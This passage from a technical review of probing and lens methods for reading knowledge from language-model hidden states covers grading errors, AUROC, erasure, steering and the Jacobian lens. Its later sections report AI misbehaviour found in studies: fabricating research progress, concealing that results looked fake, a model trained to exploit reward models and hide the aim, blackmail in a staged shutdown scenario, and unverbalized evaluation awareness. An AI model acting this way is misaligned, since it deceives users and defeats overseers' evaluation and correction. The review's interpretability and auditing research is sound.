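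Systematic grading mistakes are more dangerous, because a probe can learn to predict them from its training labels, while the model isn't trained on those labels. For example, if a grader rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, a probe can raise its score by detecting the format. Villuri and colleagues saw this with their written conclusions. Keyword matching marked 15.7% of them as correct, but only 5.5% passed strict grading by two strong language models that agreed with each other at least 99% of the time. The keyword label depends partly on an answer's wording, so anything that reflects the wording will predict the label. Testing on new arguments didn't reveal the problem, since the grader made the same mistakes there. Evaluators have to check a sample of labels by hand or with a second, independent grader.

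### Unlike metrics and a layer chosen on the test data

A gap between the probe and the model's answers is meaningful only if both are measured with the same metric. Studies often report AUROC for the probe but accuracy or sensitivity (the share of positive cases that the model flags) for the answers. A model that flags everything has 100% sensitivity but an AUROC of 0.5.

Yes-or-no answers have an AUROC too. Let *s* be the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of negative cases that the model leaves unflagged. A random positive case ranks above a random negative one if the model flags only the positive, which happens with probability *sc*. If it flags both or neither, the pair is a tie and counts as half:

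AUROC = *sc* + ½[*s*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)*c*] = (*s* + *c*)/2

This puts a probe and a set of written answers on one scale, although it can still understate what the output probabilities contain.

Choosing the probe's layer on the test data inflates the probe's score but not the output score. In the logic study, choosing the layer within each training fold instead changed the AUROC by no more than 0.001. For the smallest model, this method selected layer 18 in all 30 folds.

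### Probing for something the task does not need

A probe can read a property accurately even when that property has little to do with how well the model performs. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) trained three kinds of probe on 32 models to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, such as which verb a subject belongs to. They also tested the models on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability.

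If the probes measured grammatical knowledge that the models use, models with higher probe scores should do better on BLiMP. None of the three probes' scores had a statistically significant relationship with overall BLiMP accuracy, and even the best probe explained only about 5% of the variation between models. For single sentences in four especially hard sets, the researchers compared whether the probe found the crucial grammatical link with whether the model passed. On three of the sets, the two results agreed in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models.

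Two of the probes did predict performance on one of the 13 types of grammar, the agreement of words such as "himself" with the noun they refer to. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to detect similarity in word meaning, which should not involve grammar, and that probe predicted performance on irregular word forms. An isolated correlation between a probe and a task is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on what the probe detects.

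The study included only 32 models, and their BLiMP scores were often close together, so it could have missed a modest relationship. It also didn't alter the hidden states, so it can't rule out that the models use grammatical structure in a form that the probes capture poorly.

### A 53-point gap in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which contained a clinical hazard. The model's written replies flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%). A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers subtracted the 45.1% from the AUROC and described the difference as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

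The 45.1% is a sensitivity, so subtracting it from an AUROC mixes two metrics. By this method, a model that flagged every message would have a sensitivity of 100% and a "gap" of about −2 points. The replies left 216 of the 256 harmless cases unflagged, a specificity of 84.4%. Combined with the sensitivity, this gives an AUROC of about 0.65, so the gap in AUROC is about 0.33.

The grading script missed many warnings because it counted a hazard as detected only if the reply contained a listed phrase, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". The prompt gave "contact doctor" as an example recommendation, but that phrase was not on the list. The model also tended to address the care coordinator who had forwarded the message, with phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined script raised sensitivity to 72.9% and cut the published gap from 53 points to 25. A looser script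 can also produce more false alarms. For Steerling-8B, the other model in the study, the refined script raised sensitivity from 35.4% to 43.1% but lowered specificity from 69.5% to 66.8%.

The probe and the script also measured slightly different things. The probe learned to predict whether physicians judged that a case contained any hazard, while the script checked replies for advice to seek prompt care. At least 47 of the 144 hazards concerned privacy, taking prescriptions as directed or reconciling lists of medicines. A reply that identified a privacy problem and recommended routine follow-up would count as a miss.

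The source of the cases provides another clue. A physician wrote half of the 400 cases, and the other half were real messages from Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. The physician's cases include 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages include 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A rule that calls every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would have:

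AUROC = (132/144 + 188/256)/2 ≈ 0.83

This figure and those in the first three rows below are calculated from the published counts. Basu and colleagues do not report them.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every case harmless | 64.0% | 0.50 |
| The model's replies, original script | 70.3% | 0.65 |
| The source of the case alone | 80.0% | 0.83 |
| Probe at layer 0 | 95.5% | 0.964 |
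| Probe at layer 23 | 96.3% | 0.982 |

Source alone can't explain the probe's overall AUROC of 0.982. In about 30% of the pairs of one hazard and one harmless case, both cases come from the same source, so knowing the source doesn't help tell them apart. Even if the probe made all its mistakes on those pairs, its AUROC on them would still be about 0.94. Most of these pairs come from the physician's cases, however, so the AUROC among real messages could be as low as about 0.7.

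The source also inflates the AUROC of the model's replies. Within each source, that AUROC is only 0.57 to 0.58 with the original script, so a comparison within sources could show a gap wider than 0.33.

Visible wording could explain much more. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done at most one layer of processing. The researchers averaged the hidden states over all input tokens, so the probe's input at that layer probably encoded little more than which words a message contained. By contrast, probes in the early layers of the smallest model in the logic study reached at most 0.60, and the signal developed only in the middle layers. In the triage data, a message about a severe allergic reaction may contain words that harmless messages rarely do. The triage study has no text-only classifier to test this.

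The choice of layer matters little here, since every layer had an AUROC between 0.954 and 0.982. The labels also look sound, because three physicians judged each case independently and settled disagreements by consensus.

To settle this, researchers would have to train and test the probe within one source at a time and compare it with a classifier that uses only the words. If the probe clearly outperformed the classifier, the hidden states would contain information that the wording doesn't directly reveal. The model would still have failed to act on obvious warnings if the two performed equally well, but the probe's result would not be evidence of hidden knowledge. The physician's 200 cases are enough for a first test, but the real messages contain only 12 hazards, so an AUROC of 0.90 on them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.12.

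Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed hazards by steering, which means changing the model's hidden states as it runs. They tested four methods, each at several strengths or settings.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing medical concepts built into Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising hazard-related features found by a second network | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
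| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a similar direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 missed hazards but lost 29 correct detections, so the first method's effect was not specific to the concepts it targeted. The best result, 19 of 79, has no comparison with a random direction at the same strength. At half that strength, a random direction corrected 3 missed hazards and lost 9 correct detections, a net loss of 6, while the intended direction had a net gain of 10.

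All these counts depend on the original script. The refined one found only 39 missed hazards for Qwen, so about half of the 79 "misses" were probably replies that recommended action in different words. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the estimates, because they used the same script with and without steering. But a reply that changed from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor" would still count as a correction, even though the advice is nearly the same.

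## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass all the controls in the previous section and still read information that has no effect on the model's answer. Researchers test for an effect by changing the hidden states and observing the output, or by comparing what the probe reads with whatever determines the model's answer.

### Information that a model carries but does not need

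This problem was known before the current debate about hidden knowledge. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small neural networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still told past from present tense in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on a mixture of tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word representations. Replacing these with random ones in the simplest network cut the probe's accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%.

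In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, uses the grammatical properties encoded in its hidden states. They erased one property at a time from those states and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, it was right 94% of the time because the word was visible in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word prediction afterwards | After erasing random directions |
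|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Where a phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Erasing information about parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for erasing the same number of random directions, so BERT was using that information or something closely tied to it. Erasing information about where phrases start did not lower accuracy, although a probe could find it easily. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's hidden states, and removing any 738 would leave the model with almost no information to use.

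When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Erasing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. A model can evidently make slight use of information in one kind of task that it does not use in another.

### Erase the information

The procedure of Elazar and colleagues has four steps.

1. Train a linear probe for the property and subtract each hidden state's component along the probe's direction: *h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*, where *u* has length 1.
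2. Train a new probe on the altered states and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does barely better than always giving the most common label.
3. Run the rest of the model on the altered states and see how its answers change.
4. Remove the same number of random directions from the original states and compare.

The repetition in step 2 matters because a hidden state may hold the same information in several directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction therefore doesn't test whether a model needs the information. Even with repeated deletion, erasing the information completely can be hard. In the paper's pretrained models, it brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 cases, so the measured drops in performance are lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure.

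*LEACE* (2023) replaces the loop with a formula. When the label *z* is 1 or 0 and is known for every example, the formula reduces to

*h*′ = *h* − (μ₁ − μ₀)(*z* − *p*)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states of the two classes and *p* is the share of examples labelled 1. If the classes are equally common, each state moves by half the distance between the two averages, and the averages then coincide. Another version learns the correction from labelled examples and applies it to unlabelled ones. After either correction, a linear probe cannot achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the hidden state. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the property, and that equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5.

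Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier erasure removed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased information about the spatial extent of galaxies after the model's first block. One attention step later, a probe could read it almost as well as before the erasure. So if erasure leaves a model's answers unchanged, a researcher should probe the later layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the information.

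Studies that compare several variables show that a model can rely heavily on one decodable variable and hardly at all on another. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small models trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart they were in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Erasing the depth and distance information had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the models' attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse.

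Erasing a direction can also show that it has the opposite effect from the one researchers expected. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a 160-million-parameter model did worse than chance on a test involving repeated names. One possible cause was a direction that encoded whether a name had already appeared. Removing it lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%. Removing random directions barely changed accuracy, so the model did depend on this direction, but it wasn't the source of the errors.

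In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth direction at one layer flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while removing small sets of random features flipped it on 0.7%. The model therefore uses something along that direction, at least on some statements. An average like this can hide unused knowledge, because a model may use the information on the questions it gets right but not on the ones it gets wrong. Reporting the flip rate separately for right and wrong answers would show any such difference.

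### Steer towards the decoded answer

Steering makes the opposite change, by pushing the hidden state towards the answer that the probe reads. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested this with the kind of prompt described earlier, which asks for the task paired with one of six entities. They compared the task that the model named with the one that the probe read. If these agreed, they changed nothing. If they differed, the researchers took the average hidden state for each of the two tasks and found the direction from the model's task to the probe's. They then altered the last token's hidden state and ran the remaining layers:

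*h*′ = *h* + 0.5‖*h*‖*u*

Here *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, so the push is half as long as the hidden state. The procedure needs correct answers to train the probe but not to steer a new prompt.

Interpreting the result requires two comparisons. Steering towards the true answer shows how much an intervention at this layer and token can change the output, and steering by the same amount in a random direction shows how many errors any disturbance of that size would correct. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran all three versions on Pythia-1.4B at different stages of training, taking the directions from the probe's weights.

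| Training step | Errors | Repaired with the true answer | Repaired with the probe's answer | Repaired with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 (last) | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At the last step, pushing the model's internal representation toward the true answer corrected 89% of the errors, pushing it toward the probe's answer corrected 64%, and pushing it in a random direction corrected 8%. The size of the push therefore explains few of the corrections.

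The counts also limit how accurate the probe can be. When the probe is right, steering toward its answer is the same as steering toward the true answer, so the result is the same. The difference between 241 and 174 repairs can therefore come only from errors on which the probe was also wrong, which means it was wrong on at least 67 of the 271. By the same reasoning, it was wrong on at least 183 of the 298 errors at step 8,000. At step 1,000, steering toward even the true answer had almost no effect, so steering at that step cannot test whether the probe found anything useful.

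Steering repairs some wrong answers but also spoils some correct ones. At step 8,000, steering towards the probe's answer spoiled more answers than it repaired, lowering accuracy across all 400 test prompts from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the last step, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. The rates that Ravulapalli and colleagues report for that model, using directions from average hidden states, imply that steering repaired about 181 wrong answers and spoiled about 9 of the 129 correct ones.

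The balance was less favourable for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where steering corrected 31% of the errors but turned 36% of the correct answers into errors. Accuracy still rose by 9.5 points, but only because the model had started with about twice as many errors as correct answers. Across eight models, accuracy rose by an average of 16.8 points (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0).

In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even intervening with the true answer repaired only 18% of the errors, and intervening with the probe's answer repaired 10%. These low rates may mean only that the researchers intervened in the wrong place. The same could be true of the triage study, where the best steering method corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards. Steering towards the true answer is worth trying first, because if that fails, researchers can't learn anything about the probe from a failure with its answer.

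### Why a repair does not reveal the normal route

A repair shows that adding a certain direction to the model's activations changes its output, but not that the unmodified model uses that direction to produce its answer. For example, Ravulapalli and colleagues added the difference between the output weights of the right answer and those of the model's wrong answer at the final block. This repaired 99 to 100% of the errors in all eight models. The researchers had supplied the right answer themselves, so the method would work even in a model that held no information about it.

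Steering at an earlier layer also supplies an answer from outside, although the answer comes from a probe on the model's own hidden state. The repairs are therefore evidence that the hidden state often contained the right answer and that later layers respond when someone amplifies a matching direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha state that their results do not show that the unmodified model uses the same direction. The results also do not explain the original errors. In a separate measurement, the later layers were no less sensitive to this direction on the prompts where the model erred, so a loss of sensitivity does not appear to explain the errors.

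The bracket study offers stronger evidence of a pathway the model normally uses, because performance collapsed when the study blocked a connection that was already in use. Blocking a connection can show that the model depends on it, provided that the damage is specific, whereas adding a strong signal can activate a pathway that the model rarely uses.

A gentler repair puts the decoded answer into the prompt. Ravulapalli and colleagues restated the probe's answer before the question, which raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models. Restating a wrong task in the same format lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. But when Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on real Python programs, inserting wrong values also corrected some errors in every model, so part of the benefit there evidently came from adding text of the right kind, regardless of its content.

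### Compare what the probe reads with what drives the choice

Researchers can also train one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the answer the model will give. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, did this for tests with three or four options. Each probe has one list of weights per option. The first probe's weights define what the researchers call the knowledge subspace, and the second's define the prediction subspace.

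On benchmarks with a large gap, where the model often disagreed with the knowledge probe, the knowledge probe and the prediction probe gave the same option noticeably different scores. According to Park and colleagues' conference slides, the two probes' scores had correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 on these benchmarks and 0.97 to 0.99 on those with small gaps. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because the prediction probe imitates the model. Comparing the two probes is therefore close to comparing the knowledge probe with the model, which is how the study measures the gap.

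The slides also report that the average angle between the subspaces approaches 90° in the later layers. That is less informative than it sounds, since two random subspaces would be about 88.7° apart. Directions at right angles can also carry identical information. For example, if two numbers in a hidden state are always equal, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have directions at right angles, but their scores always match. Comparing scores on real questions is therefore safer than comparing angles.

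Park and colleagues then realigned the two subspaces while the model ran. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives each option the same score on the prediction probe as it already has on the knowledge probe. With a single direction for each probe, and leaving out constants, the change is

*h*′ = *h* + *w*ₚ(*w*ₖ · *h* − *w*ₚ · *h*) / ‖*w*ₚ‖²

where *w*ₖ and *w*ₚ are the weights of the knowledge and prediction probes. If an option scores 2 on the knowledge probe and −1 on the prediction probe, the method moves the state along *w*ₚ until its prediction score is also 2. Unlike most steering, the push differs from question to question. The table shows accuracy when the researchers applied the method at three layers.

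| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Realigned | Knowledge probe | Qwen2.5 7B | Realigned | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.6% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| BBH, algorithmic puzzles | 45.1% | 49.2% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 55.4% |
| BBH, language puzzles | 59.6% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 61.1% | 62.8% | 66.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 80.1% |
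| BBQ, bias about age | 59.9% | 72.3% | 89.1% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| BBQ, bias about religion | 67.6% | 76.5% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 80.2% | 80.3% |

Accuracy rose in every row, by 2 to 17 points for Llama and by 1 to 3 for Qwen. The number of layers sometimes made a large difference. On TruthfulQA, Llama reached 67.8% with one layer, 73.5% with three and 65.5% with six. Adding the same vector to every question, a simpler form of steering, gave 62.3%.

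On most of the knowledge exams, the knowledge probe was about as accurate as the model, so there was almost nothing to realign. Their accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on ARC-Challenge, PubMedQA and two of three subject groups from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The large gaps came from tests of misconceptions and bias. On BBQ, a bias test, the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. A probe trained on BBQ can learn how often that option is correct, which is knowledge about the test that the model may not have had. Probes trained on one benchmark also transferred poorly to most others, as expected if they had learned something specific to each test.

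Letting the model answer in its own words mattered far more on mathematics. Qwen scored 47.8% on the multiple-choice version of GSM8K and 91.6% on free answers. Realignment lowered its free-answer accuracy to 90.7% on GSM8K but raised it from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA.

### Knowing when to call a tool

The same comparison applies to models that act. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked whether models call a calculator or a search tool when they need one. They had each model answer each question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if any answer was wrong. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it.

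Need and action differed on 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and on 30.8 to 41.8% of TruthfulQA questions. These figures compare the model's action with its measured ability, so they don't by themselves show that the model recognised the need. The models also made different kinds of mistakes on arithmetic. Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2% of problems and missed necessary ones on 3.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B missed necessary calls on 39.0%.

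The definition of need is strict. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of at least one error in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If it makes even one error, the study would count answering directly as a mistake.

To look for recognition, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict need and another to predict the call. In the two models they traced in detail, most mismatches occurred when the need probe was right and the model acted against it. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles at the last token in the late layers, which is weak evidence, for the reason given above. Pushing the hidden state along the call probe's direction corrected 66 to 100% of the wrong decisions, so that direction controls the call. They did not steer along the need probe's direction and observe the calls, which would have tested use directly, and they describe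 that probe's result as correlational.

They did use the need probe to force or block calls on new questions, which reduced the mismatch in all four tests. For comparison, the last column of the table shows what the mismatch would be if the model never called a tool, calculated from the study's counts for the full datasets.

| Model and task | Original mismatch | Guided by the probe | Never calling |
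|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, removing the calculator would have achieved most of the improvement. The gain for Llama is harder to dismiss. But longer sums are visibly harder, so a classifier given only the text might also predict when the model needs the calculator. The need probe was weaker on TruthfulQA, where the wording reveals less about whether a tool is needed.

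### Acting on a belief in a game

Games allow a more practical measure: how much more a player could earn by acting on the information that a probe reads. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three models play repeated games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent who chose A with a fixed probability. The prompt listed the payoffs and all previous moves. A linear probe read an estimate of the opponent's probabilities from the last token, which the researchers call the model's internal belief. They then worked out the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief:

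best action = the *a* that maximises Σ *b*(*a*′) × payoff(*a*, *a*′)

Here *b*(*a*′) is the decoded probability that the opponent plays *a*′. Suppose A earns 8 points if the opponent also plays A and 2 points otherwise, while B always earns 5. If the decoded probability of A is 0.7, A has an expected payoff of 6.2 and is the better choice. If the opponent actually plays A with probability 0.6, A earns 5.6 points on average. A model that plays A only 40% of the time would average 5.24, so acting on the decoded belief would gain it 0.36 points a round.

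Acting on the decoded belief would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. That figure overstates how badly they played, because it counts a game even if the model put only a little probability on the worse action. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

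Part of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. When A was the better action, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, the model gave B a much lower probability that varied widely. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, as with the answer-word biases in earlier sections. Correcting the threshold might therefore remove some of this loss. For GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model from March 2026, the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

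Steering had a weaker effect. Pushing the hidden states towards a different belief about the opponent moved the model's play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In a poker game, the figure was near 50% for one of the models.

Sobotka and colleagues discuss at length another possible explanation for these weak effects. The model may act on a richer representation, spread over many directions, of which the probe captures only one part. Steering would then be weak because the probe found the wrong direction, not because the model fails to act on its beliefs.

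The researchers reply that the payoff comparison involves no steering, so whichever direction the model acts on, the comparison still shows that information available when the model chose its action would have supported better play. They add that every component of the model begins by applying a linear operation to the hidden state, so it can easily extract anything a linear probe can read. If the model acts on another representation that lacks this accurate estimate, they count that as one way of failing to turn beliefs into actions. They accept that their results do not show where in the computation the failure occurs.

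The reply succeeds for the payoffs, but it depends on defining a belief as whatever a linear probe can decode. A component can have access to information that its weights do not pick up. The definition is also least convincing in the game where the researchers measured payoffs. In that game, a linear predictor given only the information in the prompt did nearly as well as the probe, because the opponent's strategy is roughly the share of past moves that were A. The model could have calculated that share and apparently did not act on it well, but the probe adds little evidence that the model had already formed the estimate. Evidence from the output is easier to interpret here, because the researchers asked the models to state the opponent's probabilities, and acting on those stated beliefs would also have earned more than the models did.

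## Translating internal states into words when there is no answer key

Every probe in the previous sections looks for something a researcher named in advance, such as the larger of two numbers or a flaw in code. An evaluator who can't name the knowledge a model might hold, or has no labelled examples of it, needs a different method. Two such methods, lenses and trained describers, turn hidden states into readable words. A third searches those states for a direction that behaves as truth should, without using labels for which statements are true.

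### The logit lens

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described the logit lens in 2020. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and sends it straight to the output layer, as though the remaining layers did nothing:

word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))

Here *h* is the hidden state, "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output layer, and *W* holds the output weights of every token. The method produces a ranked list of tokens and needs no training.

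An online explainer, *J-Space* (2026), applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, which the prompt doesn't name. At lower layers, the lens lists tentative next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

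The method assumes that a middle layer uses the same direction for a word as the final layer does. This is roughly true of layers near the end of the model but less true of earlier ones, so readings from early layers are often gibberish.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with a measurement in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nudging one number in a hidden state at layer 20, for example, slightly changes the final hidden states of that token and later tokens. A Jacobian matrix records these changes per unit of change in the original number. If raising the fifth number by 0.01 raises the eighth number of a final state by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3.

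The researchers, who work at Anthropic, computed this matrix on 1,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged it over passages and pairs of tokens:

*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), over all *t*′ ≥ *t*

word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

Here *h*(*t*) is the hidden state of token *t* at the chosen layer, and *f*(*t*′) is the final hidden state of the same or a later token. If *J* leaves *h* unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

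The averaging matters because a matrix from a single passage mixes what a direction usually leads the model to say with how the model uses it in that passage. Including later tokens picks up words that the model may say eventually as well as the next one. On the spider prompt, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers earlier than with the logit lens.

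The lens gives useful readings in only some of the model's layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and showed little except the next word in the last few, so an evaluator would read the layers in between.

A related method, the tuned lens, trains a translation for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on six sets of prompts where the model has to work out a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered that word most often on all six, though only slightly more often than the logit lens on two of them. The tuned lens came last because it tended to produce the upcoming answer instead, which makes it a poor choice for finding information that the answer leaves out.

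### Words that appeared inside the model but not in its reply

In one test, an auditing program told Claude Opus 4.5 to look up whatever interested it, and the model searched for interpretability research. The auditor returned invented results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team and releasing unsafe models. In its reply, the model did not mention these results and instead made up research progress. At a token inside the false results, the top words in the Jacobian lens included "fake", "fraud" and "injection" (a prompt injection is text planted to manipulate a model). The hidden states therefore contained a correct assessment that the model did not share with the user.

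A second experiment forced Claude Sonnet 4.5 to begin its reply by choosing an option it had rejected earlier, for example on whether to put animal welfare ahead of low food prices. Right after the forced choice, "BUT" ranked high in the lens, but in 88% of cases the model still argued for the imposed option.

The researchers also tested a model that colleagues had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that grade replies during training, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the trained model. However, the researchers already knew the aim when they chose to count these two words. Someone without that knowledge would have had to notice them among ordinary entries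 such as "assistant" and "chat".

### Swapping and removing the words

To test whether a model uses a word that the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another. Each word has its own direction in the hidden state. If *a* is the amount of "spider" in the state and *b* is the amount of "ant", the swap is

*h*′ = *h* + (*a* − *b*)(*v*₂ − *v*₁)

where *v*₁ is the direction for "spider" and *v*₂ the direction for "ant". Everything outside these two directions stays the same. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

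Across 50 two-step questions like this, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "ant" might already contain some "6", in which case swapping the intermediate word and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. But the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to work out the animal first and then the number.

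Results were weaker when the same swap was used for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Most failures occurred where the original word was only faintly present in the lens before the swap.

A word can also be clearly readable yet have no effect on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French".

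| Task | "Spanish" visible in the lens | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Answers "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None, the text stays in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | None |

The lens can also miss information that the model has. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, yet no character count appeared in the lens. When the question asked for the count, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. This limits what can be concluded from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which counted words related to falsity in the Jacobian lens. These words were common when the original model read a false fact. In a model trained to accept facts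 supplied in the prompt, they were no more common for false facts than for true ones. The trained model may no longer treat the facts as false, or it may still represent them as false in a form the lens misses.

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest lens words at every token over a range of layers, except any that the model was about to output. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero under the heaviest version, but scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed. This suggests that the words a lens shows on such an exam often have little to do with how the model chooses its answer.

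In one staged scenario, an email assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as Sonnet 4.5 read the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The internal words evidently affected behaviour. But removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model builds on what it has already written, so some of the effect may have come through the written reasoning.

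### How far to trust a reading

None of these cases shows how often a lens reading is wrong, because nobody can look up what a model represents. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create a case where the answer is known. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognises a test, and to leave both the symbol and the recognition out of its reasoning. Telling the model that it was under evaluation raised its use of the symbol from 5.0% to 94.3% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so the model does produce the symbol in response to the idea of being tested.

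The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states that came before it. They used ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about a hidden state. None consistently beat chance.

This is the most direct evidence against relying on a lens as a detector, but the label is imperfect. When a system prompt reminded the retrained model of its habit, it put the symbol in 99.7% of its replies to MMLU questions, whereas the original model remarked that the question looked like a test in only 34.5%. The symbol may therefore partly track the format of an exam question. The researchers also fitted every method on the original model and applied it to the retrained one. They scored the lens with fixed lists of words, which could miss recognition that appears as other words.

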